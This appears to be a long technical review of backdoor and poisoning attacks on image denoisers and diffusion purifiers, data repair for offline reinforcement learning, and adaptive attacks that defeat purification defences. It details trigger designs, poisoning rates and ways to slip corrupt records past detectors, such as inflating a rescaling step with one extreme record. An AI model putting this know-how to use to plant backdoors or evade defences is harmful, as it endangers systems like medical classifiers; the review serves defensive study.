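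Adversarial training works well against the original trigger. Most of the remaining 22.2% attack success is ordinary error, since the classifier also misclassifies about 20% of unmarked images. But adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by seven to nine points. An attacker who expects it can also recover much of the lost success by designing the trigger on an adversarially trained stand-in and making it stronger, though this makes the trigger easier to see.

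Pruning removes the parts of the network that react most to small disturbances, on the assumption that they carry the backdoor. Even when guided by the full clean dataset, pruning ruined the denoiser before it eliminated the attack. According to Li and colleagues, this happened because the backdoor and normal denoising use many of the same parts of the network.

Further training on clean data may not help either. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned their altered networks for up to 50 epochs on a clean set a tenth the size of the original training data, and the backdoor remained almost fully effective. A model adapted from a backdoored one may therefore carry the same backdoor, even if whoever adapted it is honest.

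### Checking the model itself

Li and colleagues propose one check for diffusion denoisers. The tester adds so much noise to clean images that almost nothing of them remains, has the denoiser generate new pictures from the result, and runs the classifier on those pictures. If the denoiser has no backdoor, the labels should vary. A backdoored denoiser may generate pictures that contain the trigger, and a targeted trigger will then make the classifier give many of them the same label.

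In a trial with ten unaltered and ten altered models, the variety of labels clearly separated the unaltered models from those with targeted backdoors, but the results for untargeted backdoors overlapped substantially with those for unaltered models. The check also fails if the trigger doesn't mislead the classifier by itself, as with the harmless patch.

Detectors made for image generators may not work on a denoiser. Elijah, for example, searches for a trigger that makes the model produce the same output repeatedly. Li and colleagues argue that it would miss their attack, whose outputs are as varied as the marked inputs, but they did not test this. In *TEMPO-Diffusion* (2026), Aiken, Branco and colleagues adapted Elijah to their own backdoored generators. It recovered a working trigger in at most 6 of 15 attempts per setting on CIFAR-10, but in 11 to 15 of 15 on two traffic-sign datasets.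 Newer detectors include *Backdoor Sentinel* (2026), which checks whether noise behaves consistently over the diffusion steps.

Inspecting a denoiser's weights may not be enough to detect a backdoor. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) construct backdoored image classifiers that, under a standard assumption about computational hardness, no efficient test can reliably distinguish from clean reference models. Their proof doesn't cover denoisers, but it is a reason not to assume that a denoiser is safe because it passed inspection. They recommend work on methods that neutralise backdoors without having to find them.

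Adding a second denoiser from an unrelated source might help, though none of these studies tests this. The unaltered denoiser in the CIFAR-10 tests removed nearly all of the trigger's effect, so it would probably also remove a trigger that an altered denoiser had left in place. A builder could also compare the two models' outputs and inspect the images where they differ most. However, the hospital would lose more fine detail by denoising its scans twice, and the precaution would fail if both models were derived from the same backdoored original.

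### If the altered denoiser cleaned a training set

All the attacks by Li and colleagues target inputs to an already trained classifier. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured what happens when someone cleans a training set with a tampered denoiser and then trains on the result, so the next three paragraphs are inference.

If the attacker controls only the denoiser, the training images do not contain the trigger. The altered denoiser should therefore clean them much as an unaltered one would, and the classifier would learn nothing about the trigger. If the denoiser stays in use after training, the attacker can still use the trigger on new inputs. If the builder removes the denoiser after training, the attacker has only an ordinary adversarial pattern, and the tampering brings no further advantage.

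The outcome is worse if the attacker can also place marked images in the training set. An unaltered denoiser would probably remove most of the trigger, but the altered one would preserve it. If the marked images all had the same label, the classifier could learn to associate the trigger with that label, as happened in the BadNets test in the previous section. Removing the denoiser after training would not help, because the backdoor would be in the classifier. A vision transformer might also lose its relative protection, because it would learn the trigger from its own training data and the attack would no longer depend on it sharing a weakness with the attacker's stand-in model.

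A third kind of denoiser could add a trigger to every training image of a certain type, such as scans of one organ. The attacker would need no access to the hospital's archive, and the radiologists' labels would remain correct. After training, anyone could exploit the learned association between the trigger and that type of image by adding the trigger to a new scan.

The closest measurements come from diffusion models that generate training images instead of cleaning them. Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Chain Backdoor*, trained generators whose pictures of one class contained a trigger. They then trained classifiers on equal numbers of real and generated CIFAR-10 images, so that about 5% of the training set was poisoned. The table compares this with putting the same triggers directly into the training data:

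| Trigger | Success after direct poisoning | Success through the generator | Clean accuracy through the generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIG (faint stripes) | 96.8% | 99.6% | 94.2% |
| Label-consistent | 67.3% | 72.2% | 94.4% |
| Narcissus | 98.8% | 63.3% | 94.2% |
| COMBAT | 97.7% | 75.0% | 94.3% |

A generator without the backdoor gave 94.5% accuracy, so the backdoor caused almost no visible loss of accuracy. The generator left simple triggers intact but weakened those that depend on fine detail.

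Aiken and colleagues found that a generator can plant a backdoor without inserting the trigger often. In one version of their attack, it put a coloured square into only 9% to 12% of the images of one class and left their labels correct. Classifiers trained on its output then assigned test images with the square to that class 96% of the time on CIFAR-10, and 28% and 64% of the time on the two traffic-sign datasets. Accuracy on clean images fell by at most about one percentage point.

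A cleaning model has less freedom than a generator because it starts from a real picture and runs only the last part of the denoising process. When Aiken and colleagues confined the backdoor to the last half of that process, it largely failed. But Jiang and colleagues altered networks so that they added a misleading pattern while cleaning an image, with little loss of accuracy. These networks added the pattern only when the input contained a trigger, so it is unknown whether a cleaning model could recognise one class of ordinary images and mark them without visibly damaging the rest.

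## Repairing corrupted records before training a decision-making agent

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule for choosing actions, from recorded states, actions and rewards. Training cannot include new trials, so there is no way to check the records by experiment.

Faulty sensors and human mistakes put errors into training records, and attackers can add more. *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a setting in which anyone can share recorded experience and developers train on it to save money. These developers may have no clean copy, in which case a model that repairs the records has to learn from the corrupted ones. *ADG* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does this with two diffusion models, one to find the bad records and one to rewrite them.

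### From detector to policy

The method runs in four steps:

1. Train the first diffusion model, the detector, on all the records, using only the noisier part of the diffusion schedule.
2. Have the detector estimate how much noise each record already contains, and flag every record whose estimate exceeds a threshold.
3. Train the second diffusion model, the denoiser, on the records that were not flagged.
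4. Replace each flagged record with the denoiser's version, and train the policy on the repaired dataset.

Both models receive 11 consecutive time steps. One detects whether the middle step is corrupted, and the other repairs it. The surrounding steps help because a robot's joints cannot jump to a new position between one step and the next. Detection and repair were much less accurate when the models received only one time step.

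Detection and repair add little time. On one dataset, they took 0.78 hours in total, while training a policy took 1.2 to 9.4 hours.

### How detection errors spread

Suppose 30,000 of 100,000 records are corrupt, and the detector misses 5% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the clean ones. The denoiser then trains on 63,000 clean records and 1,500 corrupt ones, so corrupt records make up 2.3% of its training data instead of 30%. If the detector missed half of the corrupt records, that share would be 19%.

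A corrupted record that goes undetected enters the policy's training set unrepaired. It also trains the denoiser to treat that corruption as normal, which can make its repairs to other records worse. If a clean record is flagged by mistake, the denoiser loses a good training example, and the policy learns from the denoiser's estimate instead of the true record.

The detection threshold sets the balance between flagging clean records and missing corrupt ones. Liu and colleagues rescale the detector's estimates to run from 0 to 1 and flag everything above 0.20. In tests on a simulated walking robot, this threshold gave the most accurate repairs and the best policies. A threshold of 0.05 left the denoiser with too little data, so it overfitted, while 0.50 let too many corrupt records into its training set.

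Liu and colleagues measured accuracy against the clean originals, which a builder would not have in practice. But they used a setting of 0.20 for all their main experiments, so it may not need much tuning.

Using a single diffusion model for both jobs usually improved on no repair, but two separate models did better, probably because the two training objectives interfere with each other.

### The threshold step k_a

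A detector trained at all noise levels, as is usual, learns the corrupt records along with the clean ones. In the tests, it detected some corruption early in training but soon overfitted and lost much of this ability. Liu and colleagues therefore train it only at noise levels from a chosen step, k_a, onwards, where the added noise hides most of the difference between clean and corrupt records.

Suppose a corrupt record equals the true one plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation ι (iota). With α as defined earlier for diffusion models, the variance of the corruption relative to the added noise is

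r = ι²α / (1 − α)

The theory behind the method needs clean and corrupt records to look alike during training. For a slice of N numbers, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them is

(N/2) × [log(1 + r) + 1/(1 + r) − 1]

which falls to zero as r does. But the strength of the signal that the detector uses to separate them afterwards is r/σ², where σ² is the variance of the detector's own errors. The same r therefore has to be small for training and large for detection.

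A later k_a makes r smaller. Reducing r from 0.2 to 0.1 lowers the divergence by 72% and the detection signal by half, so moderate noise can remove much of the training problem while leaving a usable signal. The theorem guarantees that a late enough k_a exists for any required level of similarity, but it does not identify a useful one, since at the very end of the schedule all records look alike and the detector cannot pick out the corrupted ones.

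Liu and colleagues compared steps 15, 30 and 50 of a 100-step schedule on a kitchen task and a task in which a robot hand moves an object. The detector missed the fewest corruptions at step 30, and policies trained on the repaired data generally did better when it missed fewer.

### Why deleting records hurts sequence models

A builder who has found the bad records could simply delete them. How much this costs depends on how the learner uses the data.

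Some learners work with single transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. If 30% of states are corrupt at random, both states in a transition are clean with probability 0.7², or 49%, so deleting every transition that contains a corrupt state removes about half the data.

Discarding corrupted records removes far more training data for sequence models than for models that learn from single steps. The Decision Transformer (DT) predicts the next action from a window of recent states, actions and rewards still to come. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2024) use windows of 20 steps in *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling*. If 30% of states are corrupted independently, the chance that all 20 states in a window are clean is 0.7²⁰, or about 0.08%. Deleting only the bad steps and joining the rest trains the model on sequences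 with sudden jumps that will not occur when it controls a real robot.

Liu and colleagues compared clean, corrupted, filtered and repaired versions of three datasets of simulated robots. The filter removed exactly the corrupt records, but deletion still did not restore the learners' clean-data performance, especially when only a tenth of the data was available, and the sequence models failed on the trajectories it broke. Repair roughly matched perfect deletion for learners that use single transitions and clearly beat it for sequence models.

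In another test, Liu and colleagues deleted the records that the detector flagged, which did not consistently help the transition-based learners. They then used the true labels to delete the corrupted records that the detector had missed, but repair still did better. This comparison is less favourable to deletion than the one with a perfect filter, because the detector's false alarms had also removed good records.

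### Scores with and without repair

The experiments use D4RL, a standard collection of recorded robot-control tasks. Scores are scaled so that random behaviour gets about 0 and an expert about 100. The 12 tests cover simulated running, hopping and walking, each with the full dataset and with 10% of it, plus three kitchen tasks and three robot-hand tasks with 1% of the data.

CQL and IQL are ordinary learners that estimate the value of actions from single transitions. The comparison also includes two single-stage robust methods:

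- **RIQL** is a version of IQL that limits the influence of very large errors. *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption* (2023) describes how it trains several value estimators and gives less weight to records on which they are uncertain.
- **RDT** is a version of DT by Xu and colleagues. It randomly hides parts of its internal representation and gives less weight to actions and rewards that it predicts badly. It can also replace suspicious actions and rewards during training, but it does not correct states.

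RDT thus does some repair of its own, within a single training run.

In every test, 30% of the records are corrupt. Random corruption shifts each number in a state by up to one standard deviation. Gradient-based corruption, described below, chooses the shifts to make the records look less valuable. "All elements" means that the corruption also affects actions and rewards. Each cell gives the average score without repair and then with it:

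| Learner | Random, states | Random, all elements | Gradient-based, states | Gradient-based, all elements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 10.6 → 15.4 | 0.9 → 10.2 | 12.2 → 14.0 | 0.8 → 9.5 |
| IQL | 24.9 → 37.4 | 19.0 → 34.0 | 32.2 → 37.9 | 33.6 → 42.0 |
| RIQL | 24.7 → 40.2 | 22.9 → 37.0 | 31.1 → 39.4 | 27.5 → 39.4 |
| DT | 45.0 → 58.3 | 32.7 → 41.0 | 46.2 → 60.4 | 47.8 → 54.1 |
| RDT | 51.9 → 57.8 | 51.8 → 55.7 | 51.3 → 57.6 | 41.7 → 49.3 |

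Repair raises every average score, and in most cases an ordinary learner with repair beats its robust version without it. IQL with repair beats RIQL without it in all four comparisons, and DT with repair beats RDT without it in three. The exception is random corruption of all elements, where RDT alone scores 51.8 and DT with repair scores 41.0. A developer who expects corrupted actions and rewards as well as corrupted states therefore can't assume that repairing the data first will work better than using a robust learner.

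In that same column, repair raised RDT's average by 3.9 points but lowered its score on six of the 12 tests. Most of these drops are small compared with the variation between training runs, so they may be due to chance.

The benefit also depends on how much data there is. These are averages for the three running, hopping and walking tasks with random state corruption:

| Learner | Full datasets | 10% datasets |
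|---|---|---|
| CQL | 37.1 → 49.6 | 4.3 → 7.1 |
| IQL | 28.1 → 43.0 | 10.1 → 15.8 |
| RIQL | 22.7 → 44.5 | 9.7 → 11.4 |
| DT | 42.1 → 58.0 | 20.1 → 32.6 |
| RDT | 46.9 → 55.3 | 23.1 → 28.4 |

Every learner did better on a full corrupted dataset than on a repaired dataset a tenth the size. Repair also raised scores by fewer points on the small datasets, perhaps because the detector and denoiser had less training data too.

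Researchers are still improving the single-stage methods. *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Xu and Chen, 2025) changes only the optimiser, steering training towards solutions around which the loss is fairly flat. This improved both IQL and RIQL under random and adversarial corruption. *Drift Q-Learning* (2026) reports that its learner outperformed the other methods on both tasks tested when 40% of actions were random, though an older method did better on one task at lower rates.

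### How adversarial the corruption was

For the gradient-based corruption, the attacker first trains an IQL agent on the clean data to get a function that estimates the value of each state and action. The attacker then picks 30% of the records at random and adjusts them in 100 small steps to lower the estimated value, without moving any number by more than one standard deviation. In the tests that corrupt all elements, the attacker also reverses the sign of the rewards.

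This calculation does not use the detector. Liu and colleagues do not report testing an attacker that tries to keep the detector's estimate low, so their results do not show how well the method would work against an adaptive attack.

Adversarial corruption was not consistently worse than random corruption. When it affected only states, no learner did appreciably worse than under random corruption, and IQL did seven points better. When it affected all elements, only RDT did clearly worse. The rewards may be part of the reason, because random corruption replaces them with values from −30 to 30, which can be much more disruptive than changing their sign.

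Changing actions alone can do more damage. In tests by Xu and colleagues, DT averaged 38.5 with randomly corrupted actions and 22.1 with adversarially corrupted ones, while RDT fell from 56.3 to 45.3. DT learns to reproduce the recorded actions, so a corrupted action is a false label, while a corrupted state is only a misleading input. Liu and colleagues did not test repair against adversarial changes to actions alone.

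Attackers can also concentrate their changes on records that the learner's value estimates fit badly, as in *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Qiu, Zhao and Li, 2025). In one test on a walking robot, this reduced CQL's total reward from 3,718 to 681, while random noise reduced it only to 3,152.

### Corruption that does not look like noise

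The theorem assumes that each record is either clean or carries scaled Gaussian noise. The main experiments use uniform noise for random corruption, but the difference seems to matter little. On the six running, hopping and walking datasets with corrupted states, repair raised IQL's average from 19.1 to 29.4 with uniform noise and from 20.5 to 29.7 with Gaussian noise.

The method also helped when Liu and colleagues set 30% of actions to zero. The score on the hopping task rose from 14.0 to 45.5, compared with 81.8 on clean data. Missing values like these are not Gaussian, but they are not chosen to look natural either.

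An adversary has far more freedom. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) uses a common theoretical model in which the attacker can see the whole dataset and change a fixed share of it in any way. Attackers who want to avoid detection would change fewer records than the 30% in these tests. *CS-GBA* (2026) describes recent backdoor attacks that try to stay close to normal data.

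Part of the theory survives without the Gaussian assumption. Wei, Pfaff and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient Diffusion Policy*, cite a bound for any two distributions p and q whose values lie within a region of diameter D. After both receive noise with standard deviation σ,

distance after noise ≤ distance before noise × D / (2σ)

where the distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that p and q give to the same event. If 30% of records are corrupt, the initial distance between the clean and partly corrupt data is at most 0.3. To guarantee a distance of 0.03, the noise needs a standard deviation of 5D, five times the width of the whole region. Real data may need much less, but the bound gives little reassurance at noise levels that leave the records readable.

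The bound also does not cover detection. The detector flags records that seem to contain noise, which works well when isolated errors break up a smooth movement. An attacker could instead make a joint's recorded position drift slowly over hundreds of steps. Every 11-step slice would then look smooth, and the detector might estimate almost no noise. The smooth colour patterns that survived diffusion in *ECLIPSE* had a similar advantage.

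The rescaling step may offer another way past the detector. If it divides every estimate by the largest one, an attacker could add one extreme record to push the others below the threshold. Suppose typical corrupt records have a raw score of 1 and the threshold is 0.20. If the attacker adds a record with a raw score of 10, rescaling lowers the typical corrupt records' scores to 0.1, and they go into the denoiser's training set. The outliers in *SHIFT* inflated a cutoff in much the same way. The experiments would not reveal this weakness, because they limit each change to a state to one standard deviation. Capping extreme estimates before rescaling would probably prevent this.

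These attacks are untested. If either worked, the missed records would also corrupt the denoiser.

### Using poor records without repairing them

Wei and colleagues build on the same line of research but omit the repair stage. Their policy is itself a diffusion model, which generates sequences of actions instead of images. It learns the overall plan at high noise levels and the details of the movement at low ones. Training can therefore limit poor records to the noise levels where they are useful.

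In one experiment, a robot had to sort coloured blocks into two bins. The training data contained 50 correct demonstrations and 200 in which the colours went into the wrong bins. The share of blocks sorted correctly was:

| Training method | Success |
|---|---|
| Delete the wrong demonstrations | 61.0% |
| Use all demonstrations at every noise level | 22.7% |
| Use the wrong demonstrations only at low noise | 93.3% |

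Deleting the wrong demonstrations lost the information they contained about how to grasp a block. Other poor records are useful at high noise instead. For these, Wei and colleagues can train a classifier to tell good data from poor data and find the lowest noise level at which it fails. This replaces the trial and error that Liu and colleagues used to choose k_a.

Wei and colleagues' method requires a set of records that the builder already considers good, while *ADG* uses a detector to find them. The method also does not yet handle differences in what the robot observes, so it cannot be used on the corrupted states that *ADG* was mainly built to repair. It was tested on poor demonstrations, simulated data and large mixed datasets, but not against an attacker. An attacker who could add records to the untrusted set might still teach the policy a harmful movement at the noise levels where those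 records are allowed.

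## When the denoiser stays in service: attacks on incoming data

Some pipelines still need the denoiser after training. The hospital's classifier, like the two-stage DINOv2 models, was trained only on denoised images, so it needs the denoiser for as long as the scanner produces grainy ones. Anyone who can submit a scan can then attack the denoiser and the classifier together. Unlike the attack on downloaded denoisers, this attack doesn't require tampering with the denoiser.

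Most research on such attacks uses a denoiser placed in front of a classifier trained on ordinary images. In a denoise-then-train pipeline, the classifier is trained on denoised images, so it should handle the denoiser's usual errors better. In both setups, the attacker targets a denoiser followed by a classifier.

### How a small residue grows inside the classifier

In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017), Liao, Liang and colleagues first trained a denoiser on ImageNet photographs altered to fool standard classifiers. They taught it to make each pixel as close as possible to the clean original. When the alterations were up to 16 brightness levels, the denoiser reduced the average pixel error by 62%, but the classifier's accuracy fell from 14.4% to 13.8%.

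To find out why, Liao and colleagues measured the error at every layer l of the classifier, where f_l is that layer's output:

relative error at layer l = ‖f_l(denoised) − f_l(clean)‖ / ‖f_l(clean)‖

The error left after denoising was small at the pixels but grew from layer to layer. At the top layer it was nearly as large as it would have been without denoising, and much larger than the error from random noise. This is called the error amplification effect. If each of 20 layers enlarged the error by a fifth, for example, it would end up 38 times as large. Random noise does less harm because it rarely matches the patterns that the layers respond to, whereas an attacker chooses a pattern that does, and the denoiser removed only part of that pattern.

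Their remedy was to train the denoiser on the classifier's response instead of the pixels. The new loss is the difference between f_l(denoised) and f_l(clean) at a high layer, and in the version they preferred, at the final class scores. These are the accuracies in per cent:

| Defence | Clean images | Changes of up to 4 levels | Changes of up to 16 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7 | 14.5 | 14.4 |
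| Denoiser trained on pixels | 75.3 | 20.0 | 13.8 |
| Denoiser trained on class scores | 76.2 | 75.2 | 69.2 |
| Adversarial training, no denoiser | 76.9 | 69.8 | 58.0 |

The new denoiser's output contained more pixel noise than the attacked images. Liao and colleagues conclude that the denoiser partly removes the attacker's pattern and partly adds a helpful one. A version of the method won a 2017 competition against 106 other teams.

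According to a footnote in the paper, the "white-box" attackers knew the classifier but not the denoiser. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, repeated the test with attackers who knew both. They applied an existing attack to the two networks as if they were one. With changes of at most 4 levels, accuracy fell to 0%, and the attackers could obtain any wrong answer they chose. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) lists this denoiser among several input-cleaning defences that stronger attacks had broken, and proposes a denoiser with a provable guarantee instead.

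Zhou, Wang and colleagues kept the idea of training on the classifier's features. In *Removing Adversarial Noise in Class Activation Feature Space*, they trained a denoiser on images altered to disrupt those features as much as possible. In one test on CIFAR-10, their denoiser reduced the error rate to 12.8%, compared with 46.9% for the earlier denoiser and 31.8% for adversarial training. Adversarially trained networks usually have error rates far above 31.8% when attacked directly, so the attacker in this test had probably targeted only the undefended classifier.

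### When a denoiser weakens a robust classifier

A builder might expect a denoiser and an adversarially trained classifier to protect better together than either does alone. The same research group found the opposite. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training*, put three existing denoisers in front of adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers and attacked the whole chain. The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8 levels. These are the accuracies for one classifier, in per cent:

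| Denoiser in front of the classifier | Clean images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4 | 43.3 |
| APE-G | 82.5 | 27.4 |
| NRP | 82.4 | 13.7 |
| The denoiser of Liao and colleagues | 82.6 | 7.9 |
| JATP (joint training, classifier fixed) | 83.7 | 41.7 |
| JATP′ (joint training, classifier also updated) | 82.5 | 43.9 |

All three older denoisers made the system easier to attack, but this did not show in its clean accuracy. The same happened with two other adversarially trained classifiers. With a fourth classifier, accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 44.1% to between 16% and 19%.

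Zhou and colleagues give two reasons. The denoisers had trained on images altered to fool only the classifier, so they had never seen an alteration aimed at themselves. A denoiser is also a neural network that an attacker can mislead. On average, the attacked images were 7.51 units from the originals, and denoising multiplied that distance by about 2.5, to 18.68 units. Adversarial training had prepared the classifier only for changes within the 8-level limit, not for the larger changes the denoiser produced.

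JATP, their remedy, trains the denoiser on images that the attacker has optimised against the whole chain. Part of the loss keeps the denoised image close to the original in pixels, and the rest penalises wrong answers and distorted features. This removed nearly all the damage the denoiser had caused. But the best result in the table, 43.9%, is only 0.6 points above using no denoiser, and for some other combinations of classifier and attack, JATP′ was slightly worse than using none.

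JATP′ updates the classifier along with the denoiser, so it is the method most similar to a two-stage pipeline. But in the published comparison, Zhou and colleagues placed the resulting denoiser in front of other classifiers, so the reported figures do not measure how well the two networks perform together.

### Retraining the classifier on denoised images

In *Trans-defense*, Pramanick, Bansal and colleagues (2025) train a denoiser on attacked images, freeze it, retrain the classifier on its output, and then use the two together. They return to a pixel loss for the denoiser, so it could leave the kind of residue that Liao and colleagues found, but the classifier has a chance to learn to tolerate that residue.

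On CIFAR-10, accuracy on attacked images was 69–75% with the denoiser alone and 83–84% after retraining the classifier, depending on the attack. Adversarial training without a denoiser scored 59–65%. The paper describes the attacks as aimed at the classifiers and mentions no attack through the denoiser, so the attacks were almost certainly not adaptive. The denoiser of Liao and colleagues also beat adversarial training in a test of this kind, a few months before Athalye and Carlini reduced its accuracy to zero.

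The figures for retraining are also suspiciously regular. In all four CIFAR-10 tests, the score for the denoiser without retraining is exactly 10.00 points higher than the score for adversarial training. Across all three datasets, 10 of the 12 differences are whole numbers. Separate measurements would almost never produce such a pattern, and the paper does not explain it. Until someone repeats the experiment, the results are weak evidence that retraining helps even against attackers who are unaware of the denoiser.

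### Why diffusion purifiers looked robust

Diffusion models seemed to succeed where earlier denoisers had failed. In the original tests of DiffPure, Nie and colleagues' purifier, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 70.6% against attackers who knew about the defence and could change each pixel by up to 8 levels. Such attackers reduce the same type of classifier to 0% accuracy when it has no defence.

An attacker who knows the system follows the slope of the loss back to the input:

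slope at x = (effect of x on the denoised image) × (effect of the denoised image on the loss)

Liao and colleagues' denoiser runs once and uses no randomness, so both factors are easy to compute. A diffusion purifier may run its network a hundred times or more and add fresh noise along the way. Storing every step takes a lot of memory, and the noise changes the result from run to run, so evaluators used approximations.

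The crudest approximation, called BPDA, treats the denoiser as if it returned its input unchanged. Wang and colleagues show that this works for blurring and JPEG compression because they leave an image nearly unchanged, but not for diffusion purifiers, which substantially alter even a clean image. They also find that purifiers seldom restore the original image and more often smooth or redirect the attacker's change.

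Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, calculate the exact slope by recomputing each step when they need it instead of storing them all. This keeps memory use constant and roughly doubles the time. They tested three purifiers on 510 CIFAR-10 images with the 8-level limit, and based each answer on 50 purified copies. Accuracy, in per cent, was:

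| Purifier | Clean images | Attack using BPDA | Attack using the exact slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 93.3 | 86.1 | 41.8 |
| A diffusion model with discrete steps | 90.8 | 76.5 | 35.5 |
| Energy-based model | 84.5 | 49.8 | 6.1 |

The original DiffPure tests gave 70.6% rather than 86% because they used a better approximation than BPDA. On ImageNet, with a 4-level perturbation limit, attacks using exact gradients reduced the accuracy of one DiffPure system to 22%, compared with 40.9% in the original tests.

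The energy-based result is a reason to remove the purifier after training where the data allow it, as Bhat and colleagues do.

Du and colleagues also trained the discrete-step purifier on other data. With CINIC-10, which mixes CIFAR-10 with ImageNet photographs, accuracy under attack was 37.9%, about the same as before. With the FOOD dataset, it was 7.7%. Purifiers trained on flowers or faces had been good enough to remove one kind of poison from CIFAR-10, so training a purifier on separate data may be safer for cleaning a training set than for guarding a finished classifier.

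### Randomness as the main protection

DiffPure keeps about 42% accuracy even when attackers use exact gradients. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) attribute most of this protection to randomness. To separate the effect of randomness from that of actual cleaning, they gave some attackers the random numbers the purifier would use.

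One study compared two purifiers, one that adds noise in both the forward and reverse processes and one that adds it only at the start. Against ordinary adaptive attackers, their accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 47.3% and 42.2%, respectively. When attackers knew the starting noise, the first purifier kept much of its protection, while the second lost nearly all of it. The first lost most of its protection only when attackers also knew the noise in the reverse process. This suggests that the starting noise doesn't protect just by washing out the attacker's pattern, because knowing that noise should then have helped attackers about equally against both purifiers.

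An attacker who does not know the denoiser's random numbers can average the gradient over many runs. But the best change on average may not be the best for any particular run, so the attack is weaker. More averaging and more attack steps recover some of the lost strength. DiffPure's accuracy fell from 69.0% to 56.0% when attackers averaged 10 runs instead of one, and to 48.9% when they averaged 20 and took ten times as many steps.

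This protection would be stronger if the attacker had only one chance. Suppose the purifier makes a particular altered image safe 90% of the time. An attacker who can submit the image ten times succeeds at least once with probability

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%

A spammer or a forger may well be able to try that often. But an attacker who poisons training data usually has to commit to the poison before the builder draws the random numbers, and may never learn how the cleaning went.

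Liu and colleagues also try to improve the cleaning itself. Their method, ADDT, takes patterns that mislead a fixed classifier, reshapes them to look more like Gaussian noise, and fine-tunes the diffusion model on them. It raised DiffPure's accuracy from 56.0% to 62.1%, and from 48.9% to 55.8% under the stronger attack. It also helped when attackers knew the random numbers, which suggests that the model had become better at removing adversarial patterns. In this respect it did more than JATP, which barely improved on having no denoiser, though JATP's classifier was already robust. The gain was much smaller on ImageNet, at about half a point under the stronger attack.

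### Majority voting and how it fails

*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, NeurIPS 2025) argues that almost all earlier evaluations were unreliable. Some used approximate gradients. Others tried to calculate exact gradients but had bugs, such as a rounding difference that made the calculation use slightly different time steps from the purifier. Many scored each attack on a single purified copy, which is a poor measure of a system whose output varies randomly.

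They also prove that an ordinary adaptive attack optimises the entire denoising process. The denoiser's weights do not change, but the altered input steers it towards producing an image that the classifier gets wrong. They therefore argue against the usual explanation of why purification works, which is that a diffusion model returns natural images and so should not return an adversarial one. That explanation assumes the network follows the true distribution of natural images whatever input it receives.

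Their corrected tests used 256 CIFAR-10 images and an 8-level limit. Under the strict score, a system had to classify all ten purified copies of an image correctly. Under majority voting, the most common of the ten answers counted. The last column is for a different attack, described below, with 128 copies. Accuracy is in per cent:

| Purifier | Strict score, earlier software | Strict score, corrected | Majority vote, corrected | Majority vote, smooth attack |
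|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 36.9 | 17.2 | 39.5 | 3.1 |
| GDMP, which uses the input to guide denoising | 31.1 | 7.0 | 16.8 | 0.4 |

DiffPure's majority-vote result is close to the 42% that Du and colleagues found with another classifier and their own software. Two separate evaluations therefore put DiffPure at around 40% when it combines many copies. A system that purifies each input once and accepts repeated submissions is much weaker.

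The correction was smaller under the old single-copy score, where DiffPure got 48.1%. Kassis and colleagues compare this with Liu and colleagues' 62.1%, but that figure appears to be for DiffPure with ADDT. Plain DiffPure had scored 56.0%, so the like-for-like drop is about eight points.

The largest correction was to MimicDiffusion, which starts from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the image it generates. Its reported accuracy under attack was 92.7%, but the original code did not pass gradients through the guidance, which was the attacker's only way to influence the output. With that fixed, accuracy was 2.7% under the strict score and 25.8% with voting.

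Voting helps because a typical attack makes abrupt changes to individual pixels, which the added noise hides in many of the copies. Kassis and colleagues therefore designed an attack that changes neighbouring pixels together. These smooth changes survive the noise in nearly every copy, so nearly all the votes are wrong and so is the final answer. The smooth colour patterns in *ECLIPSE* survived the cleaning of training data for a similar reason.

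This attack uses a measure of visual similarity instead of the 8-level limit to keep the altered image close to the original, so the last column is not on the same scale as the others. That column shows that DiffPure's remaining robustness depends heavily on the kind of change the attacker makes.

### Adversarial training at the same budget

Correct evaluation reverses the ranking of diffusion purification and adversarial training. *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* gives figures for AWP, a form of adversarial training, with the same type of classifier and the same 8-level limit on CIFAR-10:

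| Defence and test | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| AWP adversarial training | 88.3% | 60.1% |
| DiffPure, attacker unaware of it | 88.2% | 87.3% |
| DiffPure, original adaptive test | 89.0% | 70.6% |
| DiffPure, exact slopes and 50 copies | 93.3% | 42.8% |

Both of the first two DiffPure tests favored the purifier over adversarial training. When the attack uses exact gradients, adversarial training is 17 points more accurate on attacked images and five points less accurate on clean ones. The tests used different attacks and numbers of images, but chance is not a plausible explanation for a 17-point gap. An adversarially trained classifier also gives the same answer every time, so an attacker gains nothing by resubmitting an image. DiffPure's accuracy was 30.9% when Kassis and colleagues counted an attack as successful if any of 20 copies of an image was misclassified.

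DiffPure does better when the limit applies to the total size of the change. Du and colleagues measured 77.7% accuracy under an L2 limit of 0.5. Adversarial training did not help against the smooth attack, as an adversarially trained classifier kept only 0.8% accuracy, apparently with DiffPure still in front of it.

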